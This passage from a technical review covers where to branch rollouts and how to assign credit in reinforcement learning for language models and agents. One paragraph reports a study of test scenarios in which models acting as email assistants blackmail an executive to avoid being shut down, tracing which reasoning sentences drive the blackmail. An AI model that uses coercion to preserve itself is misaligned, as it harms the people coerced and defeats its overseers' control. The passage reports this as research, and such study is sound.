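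The evidence is weaker for single tokens. Wang and colleagues sampled branches from tokens with different entropies and found that higher entropy did not reliably mean more uncertain outcomes. Some of the highest-entropy tokens were rare nouns, such as the names of months. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* tested a similar measure on written reasoning, the average improbability of the tokens in a step, and found that it located changes in value about as well as picking line breaks without looking at the text. The difference may arise because two search queries usually return different documents, while two likely next words often lead to the same argument.

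Entropy can rank prefixes in the wrong order. If the policy has ten equally likely ways to phrase a sentence, all with the same chance of success, the entropy is 2.30. The entropy is only 0.56 before the ninth step of the counting problem, where the choice between adding and subtracting changes the success rate by 80 percentage points.

Wang and colleagues try to correct for this by multiplying a token's entropy by a second factor, which measures how much recent training updates have raised the probability of the text that followed it, giving more weight to nearby text. Replacing this combined score with plain entropy lowered average accuracy by 0.9 points with one model and 1.8 with another. The second factor reflects what earlier updates made more likely, so it helps only to the extent that those updates were right. Oddly, a token that is below average on both factors also gets a positive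 score, because the formula measures each factor relative to the rollout's average and then multiplies them.

### Cutting where a branch would improve the gradient

Khomich, Hermansson and Hakimi (2026), in *EPIG-Tree*, derive a rule from the purpose of branching, which is to estimate the policy gradient with less noise. Write $\psi_a$ for the gradient of $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ and $\sigma_a^2$ for the variance of the final reward $R$ after step $a$. With the value as a baseline, the variance of one sampled contribution to the gradient at a given prefix splits into the parts that Tucker and colleagues attributed to the action and to the path after it:

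$$\mathrm{Var}\left[\psi_a(R-V)\right]=\mathrm{Var}_a\left[\psi_a A(s,a)\right]+\mathbb{E}_a\left[\psi_a\psi_a^\top\sigma_a^2\right]$$

Trying more steps from the same prefix reduces the first term, and sampling more continuations of the same step reduces the second. Entropy appears in neither term. With ten equally good phrasings, every advantage is zero and the first term vanishes. (Khomich and colleagues write the formula for the raw reward, without the baseline. In that form the first term stays positive even when every choice is equally good.)

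They then work out how to divide a fixed budget of continuations among steps. The best number for each step is proportional to

$$\frac{w\,\lVert\psi_a\rVert\,\sigma_a}{\sqrt{c}}$$

where $w$ is the weight of the step in training and $c$ is the cost of one continuation. If two steps are otherwise alike but one leads to success 50% of the time and the other 98%, the first should get about 3.6 times as many continuations. If its continuations cost four times as much, it should get half as many as it otherwise would.

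The rule needs estimates of the values that branching is meant to estimate. In practice, the trainer uses entropy to choose candidate cut points, samples a few pilot branches, and puts the remaining budget where those branches suggest it will help most. If success is very rare, all the pilot branches fail and the score contains no information about where to cut.

The rule worked well in simulated control tasks, where Khomich and colleagues could copy the simulator's exact state. It estimated the gradient more accurately than entropy-based or uniform allocation in nine of 13 environments. The other four had very few possible actions, or rewards that a small pilot sample could not estimate well. In single-turn mathematics, the differences between placement rules were within the noise of single training runs. Fixing a bug that applied credit to the wrong tokens made a far larger difference,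 raising accuracy on one benchmark from 54.7% to 78.1%.

The clearest result for language models came from Wordle, a game in which the player guesses a hidden word over several turns. A 1.7-billion-parameter model won 85.0% of games after training with this rule, 82.5% with entropy-based cuts, 80.5% with uniform cuts and 79.0% with GRPO. Each figure averages only two runs, so the 2.5-point lead over entropy-based cuts could be due to chance.

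### Cutting where the predicted answer changes

Another way to find important steps is to track which answer the model would give if it had to stop. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* does this after a rollout has finished. At each candidate line break the trainer takes the text so far, appends a phrase such as "So the final answer is", and records the probabilities of the next token. It then compares each distribution $p$ with the distribution $q$ at the next line break, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

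$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and has a maximum of $\log 2$, reached if they do not overlap. The trainer cuts just before the step with the largest change, so the new branches replace that step. It uses the predicted answers only to choose the cut point. Credit still comes from the verifier, so a misleading prediction wastes branches but does not reward a wrong answer. These short probes add about 1% to the computation per training step in mathematics and less than 5% in programming.

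A second version applies the same measurement inside the network, checking how strongly each layer already favours the rollout's final answer. It then looks for the step after which this pattern across layers changes most.

The researchers first tested the rules without training a model. They used four models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, and estimated the value at up to 128 points in each solution from 16 continuations per point. Each rule selected ten of these points. The researchers interpolated linearly between the values at those ten points and measured the error against the full curve. A rule based on changes in the predicted answer had the smallest error in all eight combinations of model and benchmark, though the researchers tested several versions of this idea. The strongest version needs refitting every time the policy changes, so they did not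 use it in training.

An external judge, GPT-5.5, also read each solution and rated the importance of its steps. It matched the two trainable versions in mathematics but did slightly worse on the science questions, with an error of 6.04 compared with 5.94 to 5.99 for the answer-based rules. Because this gap is small, the judge's accuracy seems a weaker objection to using it than the extra computation, which is at least one more model call for every step.

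For the training comparison, the researchers sampled four rollouts per prompt, cut each one once and added two continuations at every cut. Only the choice of cut differed between runs. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

| Where to cut | OLMo-3-7B, maths | OLMo-3-7B, code | Nemotron-9B, maths | Nemotron-9B, code | Qwen3-4B, maths | Qwen3-4B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 19.5 | 31.0 | 40.9 | 64.5 | 28.6 | 31.8 |
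| Least probable step | 20.7 | 29.0 | 40.0 | 62.9 | 28.7 | 31.7 |
| Change in predicted answer | 23.3 | 34.9 | 45.1 | 64.0 | 28.7 | 32.2 |
| Change inside the network | 22.2 | 31.5 | 45.1 | 62.8 | 29.6 | 31.4 |

The gains are clear for OLMo and for Nemotron in mathematics. Cutting at the midpoint was best for Nemotron in programming, and the choice of rule made little difference for Qwen. The researchers found that Qwen's siblings reached the same final answer 63% of the time after training, compared with about 5% before. This probably explains the Qwen result, since even a well-chosen cut leaves few differences to measure when siblings agree so often. Each score comes from the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, so all the rules look somewhat better than they would on new problems.

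The standard mathematics probe uses only the first token of the answer. If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, the probe can't distinguish the right answer to the counting problem, 767, from the wrong one, 701, because both start with 7. Using four tokens raised OLMo's mathematics average from 23.3% to 26.8%, but using two gave 22.8%, so part of this variation is probably noise.

A more basic limitation is that a forced answer differs from the answer the model would reach if it kept thinking. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) compared the two in 20 solutions written by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They labelled each sentence by its function and sampled 100 continuations from each point. When they forced an immediate answer, calculations caused the largest changes. When they let the model finish its reasoning, plans and expressions of doubt, including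 decisions to backtrack, mattered more than calculations or recalled facts. Many calculations carry out a decision made earlier in the text.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by estimating five digits times four bits, or 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three bits. Its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, fell until the thirteenth sentence, where it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and then rose sharply. Forcing an answer at the thirteenth sentence still gave an accuracy of zero, because the model had not yet done the conversion. A rule that chooses cuts by tracking the predicted answer could miss this sentence and cut at a later calculation.

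### Letting the model locate its own first error

Samanta and colleagues ask the model itself where a failed solution went wrong. Their argument for targeted cuts starts from conservative policy iteration, an algorithm that Kakade and Langford introduced in 2002. The algorithm visits prefixes at random, tries random steps and follows each one to the end to estimate its action value. It then builds a policy that always takes the step with the highest estimate and mixes a small amount of this policy into the old one.

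Call a prefix improvable if at least one available step has an advantage of $\tau$ or more, and let $p$ be the share of visited prefixes that are improvable. Samanta and colleagues compare random visits with an ideal version in which an oracle identifies the improvable prefixes. They call this version CPI-CARO, for conservative policy iteration with a credit-assignment reset oracle. It samples only improvable prefixes and changes the policy only there. Their theorem gives these guarantees:

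| | Samples that suffice | Guaranteed gain per update |
|---|---|---|
| Random prefixes | $N_0/(\tau^2p^2)$ | $\tau^2p^2/(8HR_{\max})$ |
| Improvable prefixes only | $N_0/\tau^2$ | $\tau^2p/(16HR_{\max})$ |

$H$ is the number of steps in a rollout, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for a step, and $N_0$ collects factors that are the same in both cases.

Targeting improvable prefixes saves samples because the gain to be measured is larger there. The average gain available is at least $\tau$ at an improvable prefix, but it may be as small as $p\tau$ at a random prefix if the other prefixes offer almost no improvement. The number of samples needed to measure an average is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so in that case targeting multiplies the number by $p^2$. If one prefix in ten is improvable, targeting needs one hundredth as many samples.

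The gain per update grows because the targeted version changes the policy only at the improvable prefixes. It can therefore make a change about $1/p$ times larger there with the same safety guarantee. The guaranteed gain also grows in proportion to $1/p$. When $p=0.1$, that would be a 10-fold increase, but the constants in the theorem reduce it to 5-fold.

These ratios compare guarantees, so they don't predict how much faster a real model will learn. They assume a perfect oracle and describe a single update. They also leave out the computation needed to consult the oracle, which has to check about $1/p$ prefixes for each one it accepts.

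Samanta and colleagues turned the two versions into training methods. Both sample ordinary rollouts until one fails, then choose a thought in the failed rollout and sample new continuations from just before it. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) chooses the thought at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) shows the model its own numbered thoughts and asks for the first incorrect one. Both methods compare only the new continuations, because including a rollout selected for having failed would distort the average. The update applies to the new text, not the shared prefix.

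With a fixed budget of eight rollouts per prompt, four ordinary rollouts plus four continuations from one cut worked better on most benchmarks than either eight continuations from one cut or four from each of two cuts. Without the ordinary rollouts, the model gets no training on how to begin a solution, because every update starts partway through one.

They trained two models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, on 400 olympiad mathematics problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. SRPO had the best result on six benchmarks with the smaller model and seven with the larger one. RRPO performed about as well as GRPO. Branching alone therefore did not help much in this experiment, and the benefit came from choosing where to cut.

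The size of that benefit is hard to judge from these tests. On olympiad problems like those used in training, the larger model scored 26.0% before training, 25.0% after GRPO and 25.5% after SRPO, so neither method improved its score. The large gains were in other subjects. In physics, the larger model scored 26.9% after GRPO and 45.5% after SRPO, but the SRPO scores had a standard deviation of 11.8 points across runs.

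The programming experiment shows learning speed more clearly. The smaller model practised on 383 medium-difficulty problems from the benchmark LiveCodeBench, and its reward was the share of test cases that its program passed. The evaluation used different test cases for the same problems. SRPO reached a given pass rate two to three times faster than GRPO or RRPO and ended with a higher one. This shows faster learning on familiar problems, but the experiment did not test new ones.

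To check the model's diagnoses, the researchers had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, identify the first failure in the same rollouts. About half of SRPO's cuts came at or before that failure, leaving a clean prefix. The rest came after it, so the error was still in the prefix when the model tried again. At least one of the four continuations solved the problem in 28.7% of cases with a clean prefix and 16.3% of cases where the prefix contained the error.

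This suggests that accurate diagnosis matters, but the two groups contain different problems. Harder problems may be harder both to diagnose and to fix, which would account for some of the gap. A clean prefix also doesn't guarantee a good cut. Restarting every solution from the beginning would always give a clean prefix, but the new rollouts would be no different from ordinary ones.

Cutting just before the first error also doesn't always help the model learn much. Suppose the policy in the counting problem added the 33 only 2% of the time instead of 25%. A rollout that failed this way would contain an obvious error, and SRPO should cut just before it. But the policy already subtracts 98% of the time, so subtracting has an advantage of only 0.02 × 0.8 = +0.016. Nearly all the new branches would subtract, so the model would learn almost nothing about that choice from comparing them. An error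 is most useful for training when the model makes it often and has a reasonable chance of avoiding it.

### Ideas that return after a cut

All of these rules select points where replacing one step changes the outcome, so they can miss an idea that the model has several chances to introduce. Suppose a solution succeeds 90% of the time with a certain idea and 10% of the time without it. The policy has three chances to write the idea down, and at each chance it does so with probability 0.8 if the idea is still missing. Before the first chance, the idea has a 99.2% probability of eventually appearing, so the value is already 0.894. Writing it down immediately raises the value to 0.9, an advantage of only +0.006. A trainer would need several thousand branches on each side to reduce the noise to that size. If the idea is still missing at the third chance, writing it down has an advantage of +0.16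 and leaving it out has an advantage of −0.64.

The small credit at the first chance is correct as a training signal, because making the policy write the idea earlier would hardly improve its results. The idea is still important, since removing it completely would lower the success rate by 80 percentage points.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measure how persistently an idea returns. They resample from the sentence that contains it. If a sentence with a similar meaning appears later in the new text, they resample again from there, repeating this until the idea no longer appears. The number of repetitions is the idea's resilience. To measure its importance, they compare the original outcomes with those of continuations in which no similar sentence appears.

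The researchers applied the method to a test scenario in which a model, acting as a company's email assistant, learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. They collected 20 reasoning traces that led to blackmail from each of four models and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. When they resampled each sentence only once, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. After they excluded continuations in which the idea returned, sentences that formed a plan stood out as more important. Statements about self-preservation, such as a declaration that survival comes first, disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling and had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail.

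The exclusion can exaggerate the importance of plans. If a continuation never mentions a plan to blackmail anyone, the model had probably already turned to something else, so the comparison partly selects for the outcome it is meant to explain. The finding about self-preservation is less open to this objection, because the effect stayed small even after the same selection. Applying the method at every sentence would also require far more sampling than is practical during training, and Macar and colleagues consider it better suited to studying finished rollouts.

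## What to hold fixed when the run restarts

Comparing two branches shows what a step was worth only if nothing else that matters differs between them. After choosing a cut point, the trainer has to restore the state of the run, pick a step to try in place of the original, and decide whether to reuse the original random draws after that step or make new ones. Each of these choices can add noise to the credit or change what it measures.

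### Restoring the model's own state

Feeding the prefix back into the model reproduces the text exactly, but the numbers inside the model can differ slightly. While a model writes, it computes intermediate results one token at a time and stores them in the key-value cache. When a trainer feeds the prefix back in, the model processes many tokens at once. The two calculations are mathematically equivalent, but a computer rounds after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on how the software splits up the text and which other requests it is handling. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the sampler picks, and then the rest of the answer can change too.

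Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how much this affects credit for single tokens. Matteson looked for close calls in rollouts on grade-school mathematics problems, where the most probable token was less than about 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up. A token's credit was the success rate of several continuations after it, minus the success rate after the best alternative token. Matteson computed each credit in three passes with the same random seeds. The first pass resumed from the original run's key-value cache, the second repeated the first unchanged, and the third cleared the cache and fed the text back in. The disagreement between the first two passes is the replica floor, the noise that remains when the method stays the same.

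In the main experiment, with four continuations after each token, re-feeding changed whether the credit was positive, negative or zero for 33.8% of tokens, compared with 15.1% for simple repetition. Across six set-ups and three models, re-feeding produced 14 to 28 percentage points more disagreement than repetition. These figures include only tokens that had non-zero credit in at least one pass. This biases the comparison towards finding a difference, because re-feeding can itself give a token non-zero credit and so bring it into the count. Counting only tokens with non-zero credit in the first pass reduces the range to 7 to 21 points.

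Most of the changes were to or from zero. With four continuations on each side, credits move in steps of 0.25, so a single changed outcome can move a credit to or from zero. Only 3.9% of the re-fed credits in the main experiment switched between positive and negative, compared with 1.1% for the repeated pass. The average shift was −0.011 (95% confidence interval −0.029 to +0.006), so the errors seem to average to zero and should have little effect on a trainer that averages over many tokens.

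Picking out individual tokens is less reliable. Matteson selected the "critical" tokens, those with a credit of at least 0.5 in either direction, and compared the sets from different passes. The overlap (the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either) ranged across the set-ups from 0.34 to 0.90 between the resumed and re-fed passes, and from 0.63 to 0.96 between the two resumed passes. Whenever the passes disagreed about a token, at least one of its credits was within one step of the threshold.

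The disagreement disappeared when Matteson switched to batch-invariant kernels, low-level routines that add numbers in the same order whatever else the processor is doing. All three passes then gave identical results on 395 tokens from ten problems, so rounding order explains the whole effect, at least in the one configuration tested. These kernels run somewhat slower. The other remedy is to resume from the cache. Some training systems may already do this without their developers noticing, because the software often keeps recent prefixes in memory.

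The audit's headline figures matter less for ordinary branch credit than they appear to. Every pass used the same seeds, so the passes would have agreed completely with exact arithmetic. Ordinary branches use new random draws, so two estimates from four continuations each would often disagree even with exact arithmetic. Re-feeding also changed the next token's probability by less than about 5% in 90% of cases. The audit's results are a greater concern for anyone trying to identify the one token that ruined an answer, and for methods that deliberately reuse the original random draws.

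### Restoring an agent's environment

For an agent, the trainer must also restore the outside environment. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a software-repair agent in a sandbox, an isolated copy of a software project that the training system can save and restore. The agent had up to 50 turns to fix a reported problem by reading and editing files and running commands and tests. The final reward was 1 if its fix passed hidden tests.

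After the agent finishes an ordinary run, the method selects up to four turns, favouring those where the policy was uncertain and those that changed something, such as by editing a file. For each selected turn, it restores the sandbox to its state just before that turn, samples a different action, and lets the agent continue to the end. The credit for the original action is the original run's reward minus the new run's reward. All other turns keep their broadcast credit. The policy trains only on the original run.

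In one example, an agent was fixing a numerical-precision bug. At its third turn it opened the test file and found the tolerance it needed, and its fix passed. The replay started from the same point, but the agent opened a documentation file instead and never found the right value, so opening the test file got a credit of +1. Li and colleagues note that one pair of runs cannot establish that the action made the difference. The second run might have failed later for an unrelated reason.

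Even after the files are restored, the same commands can give different results. Some tests pass or fail depending on the order in which they run, the time zone or the state of a website. Li and colleagues therefore ran the known correct fix for each task three times, with different random seeds and test orders, and kept the task only if the results were identical. This removed 6.8% of the candidates from one collection and 9.4% from another, leaving 3,472 tasks. They also used a frozen copy of the package index so that every installation fetched the same files, and replaced live web requests with recorded responses.

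After 40 hours of training on the same hardware, a 14-billion-parameter model trained using branches to assign credit solved 41.7% of the 500 real software problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.7% for GRPO. The lead disappeared in a smaller test when restoring and replaying took four times as long. Another small test replaced an original run with a better branch whenever one turned up, then applied GRPO. This method scored 34.4%, compared with 36.2% for using the branches to assign credit and 33.3% for GRPO without branches.

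To test how much imperfect restoration matters, the researchers replaced the tool output at some replayed steps with output sampled from earlier reruns of those steps. Accuracy fell from 36.2% with no replacements to 35.6% with replacements at 5% of steps and 34.8% at 10%, still above GRPO's 33.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run. The injected errors were also roughly symmetric, so they mostly added noise. If a sandbox always restored a slower machine and the new runs timed out as a result, every original action would look better than it was, and adding more branches would not fix this.

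### Choosing what to try instead

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* requires the alternative to differ from the action taken. This seems sensible, since running the same action again appears to be a waste, but it changes what the comparison measures. An action's advantage is only $1-p$ times the gap between that action and the policy's other choices, where $p$ is the action's probability, because the policy's average includes the action itself. A trainer who excludes the original action and draws from the rest of the policy in proportion measures the whole gap:

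$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,\text{other})=\frac{A(s,a)}{1-p}$$

With $p=0.9$, an advantage of 0.02 is estimated as 0.20 when the draws exclude the original action. If the draws could repeat it, the expected difference would be zero in nine comparisons out of ten and 0.20 in the tenth, so the average would be the correct 0.02.

Multiplying every credit by the same number would do little harm, but the factor $1/(1-p)$ is largest for the actions that the policy already prefers. When there are only two possible actions, this happens to cancel. In the counting problem, subtracting the 33 would get +0.8 instead of +0.2, adding it would get −0.8 instead of −0.6, and the expected update would simply double. With three actions, the update can point the wrong way:

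| Action | Probability | Success rate | Advantage | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.05 | +0.25 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.45 | −0.50 |

A and B are equally good, but A gets more than four times as much credit because the policy takes it more often. Suppose the policy computes a separate raw score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities. The expected change in an action's score is then proportional to its probability times the difference between its weight and the average weight. With advantages as weights, the average is zero, so B's score should change by 0.1 × 0.05 = +0.005. With the measured gaps as weights, the average is +0.16, so B's score changes by about 0.1 × (0.06 − 0.16) = −0.01, even though B is better than the average action.

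Li and colleagues state that their measurement equals the advantage only if the alternative can repeat the original action. Their method skips turns where the policy is nearly certain, which avoids the largest distortions. It also samples alternatives at a slightly higher temperature than the original runs, so $A/(1-p)$ only approximates its credits.

*Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by choosing the alternative from the prefix alone. Its method, PCCC-RL (for prefix-conditioned counterfactual credit), trains agents that answer questions by searching for passages, reading them and checking claims. The rule for drawing an alternative can use the question, the passages found so far and the list of legal actions, but not the action the agent took or anything that happened afterwards. The average reward of the alternatives then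 depends only on the prefix, so it cancels from the expected gradient, as any such baseline does. If the choice of alternative depended on the action taken, the baseline would too, and it would no longer cancel. A trainer that always paired a bad action with a worse one, for example, would train the policy to prefer the bad action.

The alternatives can be drawn from a distribution other than the policy. In the table above, drawing A, B and C with equal probability gives a baseline of 0.43 and weights of +0.17, +0.17 and −0.33. These weights all differ from the advantages by the same amount, so the expected update is still exactly right.

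Each comparison in PCCC-RL restores the tools twice, once for the original action and once for the alternative, and runs both to the end. That is too expensive to do for every action, so a separate model predicts each action's credit, $d$, and the trainer replays the action with a known probability $q$. If the replay happens, $S=1$ and the trainer observes a difference in reward $D$. Otherwise $S=0$. The credit is

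$$\hat\Delta=d+\frac{S}{q}\,(D-d)$$

Suppose the prediction is 0.1 and the trainer replays the action with probability $q = 1/5$. Usually there is no replay, and the credit is 0.1. If there is a replay and the original action wins, so that $D=1$, the credit is 0.1 + 5 × 0.9 = 4.6. Dividing by $q$ compensates for the actions the trainer skipped, so the average credit is correct even if the predictions are poor, but the credit for a single action is occasionally very large.

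Meng and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the agent also cited all the supporting evidence. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two benchmarks whose questions require linking several facts, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% and 36.8%. A version with the same number of replays but uncorrected predictions scored 52.5% and 33.0%. This comparison tests the effect of the correction but not the choice of alternative. The benefit took many updates to appear. When both kinds of credit came from the same replays and the model was updated once, the differences were 0.12 and 0.36 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

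### An average effect and the effect in one run

Even with a restored state and a well-chosen alternative, the outcome depends on luck in the later steps. A new branch makes its own random draws, so it shows what tends to happen if this step changes, but not whether this particular run would have succeeded. Suppose a search agent writes a poor query, later happens to guess the right name, and succeeds. A branch with a better query might fail only because it did not make the same guess, and the poor query would then get a credit of +1.

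*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) uses a small example to separate the two questions. An agent that acts at random first chooses between two paths. On the skill path, its last action determines whether it gets a reward of 1 or 0. On the luck path, a coin flip determines the reward, whatever the agent does. Both paths give an average reward of 0.5 under this policy, so the first action has an advantage of zero either way. But suppose that in one run the agent chose the skill path and then took the action that earns a reward of 1. Changing only the first choice would have lowered the expected reward from 1 to 0.5, so the first choice helped in that run.

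Someone investigating a particular failure may want to know the effect of a change in that run. A trainer needs the average effect, because the policy gradient uses the advantage. Comparing runs that share the same random draws is still useful in training, because the differences average to the same advantage, usually with less noise. The vine scheme reused random numbers across its simulated branches for this reason. With a language model, much of the randomness comes from the sampler, so the trainer has to reproduce the sampler's draws even after the text has changed.

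### Twin runs with the same random draws

The Gumbel-max method makes this possible by separating the model's probabilities from the randomness in sampling. For each token in the vocabulary, the sampler draws a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and converts it into noise, $-\log(-\log u)$, which follows a Gumbel distribution. It adds this noise to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. This procedure selects each token with exactly its original probability. Once the noise is fixed, the model's probabilities fully determine which token is picked.

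Suppose the policy gives "subtract" a probability of 0.75 and "add" 0.25, and the noise is 0.2 for "subtract" and 2.0 for "add". Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives −0.09 and 0.61, so the sampler picks "add". If a small change earlier in the text shifts the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the same noise gives −0.02 and 0.39, and the sampler picks "add" again. Over random draws of the noise, the choice is the same before and after the change 95% of the time, compared with 65% if the noise is drawn independently each time.

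Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Same Luck, Different Choice*, built a training method on this idea for agents that answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The search engine always returns the same passages for the same query, and the verifier always gives the same answer the same score. The sampler's noise is therefore the only source of luck. Their method, TWICE, estimates the credit for a turn as follows:

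1. The agent completes an ordinary run. A pseudorandom function generates the noise for each token from a key made up of the run, the turn, the line within the turn and the position within the line.
2. At the chosen turn, the policy samples an alternative with new noise, and the search engine returns the results for it.
3. The agent continues from there, using the original keys, and so the original noise, for every later turn.
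4. The credit is the original run's reward minus the reward of this twin run.

With TWICE's keys, the twin uses the same noise as the original at the start of each later turn and again at the start of each new line. If the sampler instead numbered tokens from the start of the run, an alternative query that was one word longer would shift all the noise after it. The policy samples the alternative without excluding the original turn, so the two can be identical. The twin would then be identical to the original run, so the trainer records a credit of zero without running it. This happened for 5.2% of alternatives early in training and 29.4% by the end, as the policy became more certain.

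No key repeats within a run, so every twin is an ordinary sample from the policy and the average credit is exactly the advantage. Sharing the noise only changes the variance. If $U$ is the reward of the original run and $U'$ the reward of its twin, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(U-U')=\mathrm{Var}(U)+\mathrm{Var}(U')-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(U,U')=(1-\rho)\left[\mathrm{Var}(U)+\mathrm{Var}(U')\right]$$

where $\rho$ is twice the covariance divided by the sum of the two variances. With independent branches the covariance is zero, so sharing the noise multiplies the variance by $1-\rho$. Surio and colleagues measured an average $\rho$ of 0.57. One twin pair is then worth about 2.3 independent pairs.

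Sharing helps most when the decision matters little. For decisions with an absolute advantage below 0.05, $\rho$ was 0.72, because a change with little effect usually leaves the rest of the run unchanged. Above 0.4, $\rho$ was only 0.21. With independent branches, the number of pairs needed to find the sign of a small effect grows with the inverse square of the effect's size. Twins mostly differ when the decision made a difference, so as long as they rarely differ in the wrong direction, the number grows only with the inverse of the size. An effect one tenth as large then needs about ten times as many pairs instead of a hundred.

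To check the credits, Surio and colleagues estimated the true advantage of 1,036 decisions from 128 rollouts each. Among decisions whose advantage was at least 0.05 in size, the credit had the wrong sign 21.7% of the time with an independent branch, 6.9% with a twin, and 31.8% with GRPO's broadcast credit.

Much of the improvement comes from ties, where both sides get the same reward and the pair counts as neither right nor wrong. During training, 71% of twin pairs tied, 7% had the wrong sign and 22% had the right sign. With independent branches, 48% tied, 22% were wrong and 30% were right. A single twin pair therefore gives the right sign less often, but it is right about three times as often as it is wrong, compared with about 1.4 times for an independent pair. In a small artificial task with computable true advantages, one twin pair was no better than one independent pair at guessing the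 sign when a coin flip settled ties. With 16 pairs, twins were right 89% of the time and independent branches 76%. For training, a tie is better than a wrong sign because it adds nothing to the update.

TWICE adds the twin credit to GRPO's broadcast credit. Averaged over seven question-answering benchmarks, it raised the share of exactly correct answers from 37.4% to 42.7% with a 3-billion-parameter model and from 42.0% to 46.5% with a 7-billion-parameter model. When the researchers gave the twins independent noise and changed nothing else, the smaller model scored 41.2%. Sharing the noise therefore accounted for 1.5 points of that model's 5.3-point gain, and most of the rest came from assigning credit to individual turns.

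The method needs tools that give the same response to the same request. A search of a fixed collection does this, as do many simulators and code sandboxes. A live web search does not, unless the trainer stores the results. Inconsistent tools weaken the match between twins but do not bias the average, as long as their randomness favours neither run. When Surio and colleagues replaced each retrieved passage with probability 0.3, $\rho$ fell to 0.36, and TWICE still beat independent branches by 1.7 points. The rounding differences that Matteson measured have a similar effect, because they can make a twin pick a different token from the same noise.

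### When the environment cannot be replayed

Some environments can't be snapshotted or rerun with the same random events. A trainer can instead learn a model of the environment and use it to predict how alternative actions would have turned out. An ordinary world model predicts what happens next from the current state and the action, so it has to predict the random events as well. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) proposes a counterfactual world model, which also takes what actually happened as input and predicts only how a different action would have changed it.

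Learning a counterfactual model can be much easier than learning an ordinary one. In one experiment, an agent tries to hit a target number, and random noise shifts its choice. If the agent chooses 3 and lands on 5, the noise must have been +2, so choosing 4 with the same noise would have landed on 6. A counterfactual model only has to learn this addition, while an ordinary model has to learn how the noise is distributed and still does not recover the noise in this particular attempt.

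The training method, REINFORCE Look Back, generates several alternative runs with the counterfactual model and compares each run with the average of the others, as RLOO does. Kim and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient is unbiased if the predictions are exact under some causal model that gives every outcome the right probability. The causal model does not have to be the true one. Causal models that give the right probabilities can still differ on what would have happened in a particular run, but these differences average out, so each model gives the correct average effect.

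The variance falls when luck affects all actions in roughly the same way, for instance when bad weather hurts every choice equally. It can rise if luck changes which action is best. With groups of four runs, the variance is provably lower than RLOO's if the spread due to shared luck is at least 3.8 times the spread due to luck that affects actions differently.

A counterfactual model can learn from pairs of runs with the same random events and different actions, but producing such pairs requires a simulator. Kim and colleagues avoid needing one by training a world model that turns random noise into a prediction. They run the model backwards to find the noise that would have produced what happened, then change the action and run it forwards with the same noise. They tested this on the dinosaur game in the Chrome browser, where the player jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. When the model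 predicted a jump in place of standing still, it mostly kept the obstacles where they had been, while an ordinary world model often generated different ones.

Agents trained with the counterfactual model hit 3.8% of obstacles, compared with 7.9% for agents trained with the ordinary one. Across 15 training runs, the standard deviation was about 1 point with the counterfactual model and 14 points with the ordinary one, so a few failed runs probably explain much of the gap. None of these experiments involved language models. For an agent that books travel on a live website, the counterfactual model would have to predict how the site would have responded to a different click. If its predictions were consistently wrong, the credit would be biased, and sampling more predicted runs would not remove the bias.

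## Turning branch outcomes into credit and an update

Once every branch has a score, the trainer turns the scores into a weight for each token. Published methods use different formulas, and their weights for the same outcomes can differ by a factor of four. The methods also train on different parts of the tree, which changes how much each decision counts in the update.

### One tree under five formulas

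Suppose the model continues a prefix in two ways, A and B, and then finishes each four times. The prefix is the root of a small tree, and the eight endings are its leaves. The endings after A score 1, 1, 0 and 1, and those after B score 0, 1, 0 and 0. Averaging these scores gives estimated values of 0.75 after A, 0.25 after B and 0.5 at the root.

The simplest credit is the value after a step minus the value before it, so A gets 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) computes credit from the leaves upwards. It averages the rewards to get a value for each segment (a stretch of text between two forks), then subtracts the average value of all segments that start at the same fork. A still gets +0.25 in its one failed rollout, and the failed ending gets 0 − 0.75 = −0.75.

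The root's average includes A's own leaves, which pulls the baseline towards A. He et al. instead compare each sibling with the average of the others, which gives an unbiased estimate of A's advantage, 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.50. In their method each sibling has a single ending, so the values are individual rewards. With $k$ siblings, subtracting the average of all of them gives only $(k-1)/k$ of this credit. This is harmless if every fork has the same number of branches, but if some have two and others have six, credits shrink by half at the two-branch forks and by a sixth at the six-branch forks.

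A trainer can also divide by the siblings' standard deviation, as GRPO does with whole rollouts. A then gets (0.75 − 0.5)/0.25 = +1. Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, compare each segment with both the root and its parent, then divide by the square root of the number of leaves below it:

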